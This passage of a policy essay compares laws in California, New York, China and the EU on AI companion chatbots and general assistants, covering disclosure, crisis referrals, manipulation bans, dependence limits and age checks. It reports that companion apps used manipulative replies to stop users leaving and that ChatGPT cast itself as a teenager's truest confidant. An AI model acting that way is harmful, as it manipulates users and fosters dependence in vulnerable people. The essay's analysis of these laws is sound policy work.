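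Two stricter American laws have passed but are not yet in effect. California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026, and most of its requirements begin in July 2027. New York's governor signed S9051B on October 28, and it applies from January 1, 2027, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

The European Union has no law specifically for AI companions, though Negreiro and Anaç (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, note that its general laws on AI, online platforms and personal data may apply. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on September 17, 2026, would add rules for chatbots that minors can use. Two measures elsewhere are also still proposals. A British plan would restrict "intimate functionalities" for under-18s (Tech Policy Press), and a bill in the US House of Representatives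 would make developers regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence (Whitford, 2026).

These laws also differ in whether they cover Ruth's assistant, which its developer never sold as a friend. SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says this probably includes some general assistants. New York's 2025 law exempts systems used primarily for efficiency, research or technical help, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins, so the maker of a general assistant could argue that the assistant is exempt. S9051B closes that gap by exempting such tools only if they can't respond on other topics. China exempts work assistance and education.

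The table sorts the legal tools by how far they reach into users' private lives.

| Tool | What triggers it | What the provider must do | Covers adults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | In California, a chatbot that a reasonable person would take for a human | Tell users that it is artificial | Yes |
| Crisis protocol | A user mentions suicide or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service | Yes |
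| Timed reminder | Continuous use for three hours in New York or two in China | Tell users that it isn't human (New York) or how long they have been chatting (China) | Yes, though California's covers only known minors |
| Ban on manipulative design | In China, a user who wants to leave | Stop at once, without prolonging the conversation | Yes in China, but US bans mostly protect minors |
| Ban on fostering dependence | In California from July 2027, a provider that admits children | Limit time and memory, and take reasonable steps against encouraging emotional reliance | Only if the provider treats everyone as a child |
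| Duty to direct users to people | Only a crisis, in California and New York | Nothing beyond the crisis referral | Only in a crisis |

### Disclosure, crisis referrals and reminders

Requiring chatbots to disclose that they are software interferes least with how people live, but it does little for most of them. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, requires a notice only when a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Ruth knows she is talking to software, so she may never see one. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires companions to show users a notice when an interaction starts, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours as it continues. Washington goes further than other states by forbidding chatbots to claim to be human to any user.

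Crisis protocols are stricter, because a provider may not operate without one. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion unless it tries to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a service such as the 988 hotline. This is the only case in which these states already require software to direct adults to other people. Neutralists can accept it, since a suicidal crisis is a strong case for soft paternalism and the user can still ignore the referral. From July 2027, California will also collect annual figures on how many referral notices each company has issued, though these won't show whether anyone called.

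The timed reminders depend on the length of a single session, so they miss most regular users. If Ruth talks to an assistant for 50 minutes every evening, she will spend 25 hours with it in a month without reaching New York's three-hour limit or China's two-hour one. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of SB 243 would have notified all users at the start of each conversation and every three hours. It would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use. The final law kept the three-hour reminder only for users the company knows to be minors and has no rule on rewards. SB 1119 repeals that reminder from January 2027, apparently leaving California's minors without one until SB 1119's own rules begin in July.

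### Manipulation, dependence and a preference for people

China's rules apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction". *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) reports that a provider must stop the service immediately when a user asks to leave and may not keep the user talking. This requirement would outlaw the replies De Freitas and colleagues found when they said goodbye to companion apps. It protects a decision the user has already made, whether she is leaving to meet a friend or to read alone, so a government that is neutral about how people live could adopt it.

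SB 1119 has similar rules for children, requiring reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Even Danaher, who thinks people can be friends with robots, could support these rules, because a good friend wouldn't do such things.

Danaher would have more trouble with another item on California's list, "Encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". The rule applies even if the chatbot is honest and the child benefits, yet the law doesn't discourage software from telling a child to rely on a friend. Legislators could defend the rule on neutral grounds by saying that companies profit from children's reliance, but that wouldn't justify applying it to a chatbot that a charity runs for free, and the law makes no exception for charities. The more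 natural explanation is that legislators think human support is better for children.

New York shows its preference more plainly. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. Some involve deception or danger, such as encouraging a child to keep secrets, but not all do. For example, a chatbot may not imply that it has a personal relationship with a minor, even if the minor knows it is a machine. The state's attorney general can also ban any other feature that simulates companionship. The European Commission has a similar aim. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

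A law can favor human company over AI company without requiring anyone to seek it. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules under which providers must not make replacing social interaction a design goal. This limits how companies plan their products but places no duty on users, and a company could comply without its chatbot ever mentioning other people. Liu Xiaochun, a law scholar whom 杨 quotes, wants systems to remind confused users that they are talking to a machine and thinks such users should be encouraged to spend more time with real people, but the rules don't require this.

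New York's law may make it harder for an assistant to encourage human relationships. Suppose a 15-year-old asks for help with algebra and mentions eating lunch alone. If the assistant asked "Are you lonely?", that could count as an unsolicited question about emotions. Saying "You said last week that Priya was kind to you" would use a personal matter from an earlier session, which the law forbids. "I think you'd feel better if you joined something" might count as a personal opinion. The assistant could still say that many schools have lunchtime clubs. The law therefore lets the assistant give information but allows few of the remarks a friend would make. It may also conflict with OpenAI's policy of nudging teenagers towards trusted adults.

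### The problem of defining dependence

The KIDS Act would require providers to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, calls this the proposal's toughest challenge. AI companions are useful partly because they can comfort lonely teenagers, and a child can return to one often without obvious harm. But a pattern of messages may be harmful even if each message is harmless. For example, a companion might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say that it missed her and invite her to come back whenever she feels misunderstood.

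A chat log doesn't show whether a child's reliance on AI crowds out other support or interferes with daily life. Two 16-year-olds might each talk to the same chatbot for an hour a night about the same worries, though one sees her friends all day at school and the other has stopped answering her friends' messages. Their logs could be nearly identical, and a provider could tell the two teenagers apart only by asking about their lives or by monitoring them more closely than most parents would want.

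Legislators have tried different ways around this. New York bans listed features, so nobody has to prove that a particular child became dependent. But the list also covers much that is harmless. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which might be encouragement or illegal flattery. The law also covers features that produce a forbidden reply "at any point" in an interaction, so a single lapse might break it. California instead asks for "reasonable measures", along with risk assessments and independent audits. This is more forgiving of accidents, but a company can document its measures thoroughly without finding out whether they worked.

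Because the Commission names the harm itself, providers can at least test for it. A provider could randomly give some users a warmer version of its chatbot and compare how dependent the two groups were months later. However, the results would depend heavily on the length of the test. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of ChatGPT's voice or assigned topic on emotional dependence after four weeks. A provider could cite such a result as evidence that an expressive voice is safe, though it does not rule out an effect after a year. Ethics committees might also hesitate to approve a trial designed to find out what makes children dependent.

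### Extending the rules to general assistants

Shi and colleagues argue that laws aimed at companion apps miss most of the problem, because people drift into emotional conversations while doing something else. They want laws to cover general assistants unambiguously, and to address how people's habits change over months as well as what happens in one session. Their proposals are:

- a warning when people sign up that using AI may reduce their preference for human support, and that AI is no substitute for human connection
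- a notice when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support
- periodic prompts to share the same concerns with a friend, a relative or a professional
- a limit on how much an assistant remembers between emotional conversations
- a ban on rewarding emotional support for the engagement it produces
- independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes with falling human contact

The argument for covering general assistants is strong. Most people who use AI for company use a general assistant, and the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that separating companions from other chatbots used for companionship isn't meaningful for policy. But the best evidence that AI displaces human contact supports a different remedy. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so a notice about emotional support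 would not have appeared in most of their conversations.

Alerts also become less reliable when they cover products that few people use emotionally. Suppose a detector catches a share *s* of the cases it should catch and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. If the true share of cases is *p*, the fraction of its alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{s \times p}{s \times p + f \times (1-p)}$$

The table assumes a very good detector, which catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, and Shi and colleagues put emotional support at about 3% of interactions with general assistants. The 10% figure for a companion app is invented.

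| What the detector looks for | True share | Correct alerts per 100,000 | False alerts per 100,000 | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attached users of a general assistant | 0.15% | 135 | 999 | 12% |
| Emotional conversations with a general assistant | 3% | 2,700 | 970 | 74% |
| Dependent users of a companion app | 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |

If a general assistant used the same software that works well on a companion app, seven in eight of its dependence alerts would go to the wrong people. A notice that a conversation has turned emotional would be right more often, but a man writing a eulogy for his father, for example, would already know that the subject is emotional.

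Users seem to approve of suggestions to contact people, but no trial has isolated the suggestions' effect. The prompts Shi and colleagues propose are at least more useful than repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human, which may hurt people who have nobody else. Their main weakness is that they are periodic. On a schedule set by law, Ruth could be prompted again after she has already said no, or encouraged to contact a relative who is violent. If a law requires such prompts at all, it should let users end them and let providers leave out relatives.

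Limits on memory could make this worse. A woman who has told her assistant never to mention her father needs it to remember that. SB 1119's restriction on memory exempts information needed for a child's safety or preferences, and the KIDS Act would let providers reuse earlier conversations where safety requires it. S9051B has no such exception. Brinsa repeats another example from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might be barred from using what it knows to warn her.

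The proposed audits would look for a correlation between heavy emotional use of AI assistants and less human contact. Studies have already found such correlations, but they can't show whether assistants reduce human contact or people who lack it turn to assistants to make up for it. Regulators would learn much more by requiring the largest developers to run randomised trials of their assistants' default behaviour and publish the results, whatever they are.

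### Why minors get different rules

Liberals have long made an exception for children. Mill limited the principle in *On Liberty* to people with mature faculties. A 12-year-old's choice to confide only in a chatbot is less fully her own than Ruth's, because the child has less experience to compare it with and has not settled what she values. Other people already have authority to make some decisions for her. She is also still learning how to quarrel and make up, and if she doesn't learn now, she may lose options she would have wanted as an adult.

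Specific tragedies have also shaped the laws. SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. Shi and colleagues describe his family's Senate testimony that ChatGPT had presented itself over months as his truest confidant and claimed to know him better than his brother did. The Raines have sued OpenAI. California's law now requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it understands them because of a special relationship.

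The evidence about children is much thinner than the laws' detail suggests. Almost all the trials of AI companionship and loneliness recruited adults, so the strictest rules protect the group that researchers have tested least. A Chinese survey of more than 8,500 minors, which 杨 cites, found that over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people. That is worrying, but it doesn't show that they have given up their friends. The best defence of these laws is precaution, since a mistake in childhood may be harder to undo and most adults accept that children need some limits.

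Precaution would justify loosening the rules as children get older, but the laws do this only in part. From July 2027, California's default settings will limit every child to one hour with a chatbot at a time and two hours a day, whether they use it for algebra or companionship. Only a linked parent can change these settings. A 17-year-old whose parents refuse to link an account will have the same limits as a ten-year-old, though the law allows slightly more memory from age 16. At 18, she will lose nearly all of these protections at once, even if she is more isolated than ever.

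### What gives regulators the right to decide

Elected legislators have a public mandate that developers lack. Californians can vote out the legislators who passed SB 1119, which the state's Senate approved in its final form by 39 votes to none. The law is public, courts can interpret it and legislators can amend it. This argument is weaker for China's rules, because Chinese citizens can't vote out the five government bodies that wrote them.

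Regulators can also change companies' financial incentives. A companion app that gives up the hints that keep people from leaving may lose users' time and subscriptions to its rivals, but not if every app has to give them up. Fines give companies a financial reason to comply. New York can seek up to $25,000 for each violation of S9051B. California can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent design that affected 10,000 children could cost a company $50 million.

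But the case for neutrality is stronger against governments than against companies, since Ruth couldn't switch to a rival if the law made every assistant nag her. Legislators would also be choosing one default for the scholar, the hermit and the woman avoiding her family. Civil liberties groups make a similar complaint about rules for children. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects to a bill in Congress because it would impose one approach to parenting on all families. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that is costly to follow and protects few children. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

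Rules that protect only children also affect adults, because companies have to find out who the children are. S9051B requires providers to withhold the listed features from every user until they have determined that the user isn't a known minor. In New York, Ruth would therefore get the children's version until she passed an age check. Providers must offer at least one method that doesn't use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to them, and they must delete the information afterwards. In California, her phone's operating system could pass on her age bracket, but if she used a web browser, she might have to let her age be estimated from her face. Such checks may deter someone who wants to ask about an affair or a frightening symptom. A provider could instead skip the checks and give everyone the child protections, including the two-hour limit.

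People with few alternatives could lose the most when companies withdraw AI tools. 杨 reports that several large Chinese platforms, including Doubao and Qwen, suspended their customisable characters around the time the new rules arrived. These characters included virtual partners and recreations of people who had died. Some users may have been better off without them, but some people have no other source of mental health support, and losing a chatbot does not give them a friend. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a lobbying memo against an earlier version of S9051B, similarly argues that poorer students who use AI in place of private tutors would suffer most if companies withdrew their tools.

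In the United States, the Constitution may also limit what regulators can make an assistant say. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that S9051B's vague wording raises free speech concerns. A duty to encourage contact would raise a further problem because it would compel speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their own services. "This is an AI" and "you have been chatting for two hours" fit that description fairly well. The warning that AI is no substitute for human connection is harder to call uncontroversial, since Danaher, for one, would dispute it. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court sided with pregnancy centres that objected to posting notices about services the state offered, including abortion. A law that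 made an assistant tell Ruth to ring a friend would resemble those notices, since it concerns something other than the product.

Ruth might also misunderstand a legally required prompt. If the assistant suggested in its own voice that she talk to a friend, she could think it had noticed something wrong with her, even though everyone had received the same message. A label saying the law requires the message would correct this, though she would probably learn to ignore it.

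Regulators can help Ruth without deciding how sociable she should be. They could require every assistant to offer a setting for social suggestions and to follow her choice until she changes it. They could also forbid companies from training assistants to prolong conversations that users are trying to end. If a government wants people to have more company, it can pay for the library to stay open on Saturdays, which would also help people who have never used a chatbot.
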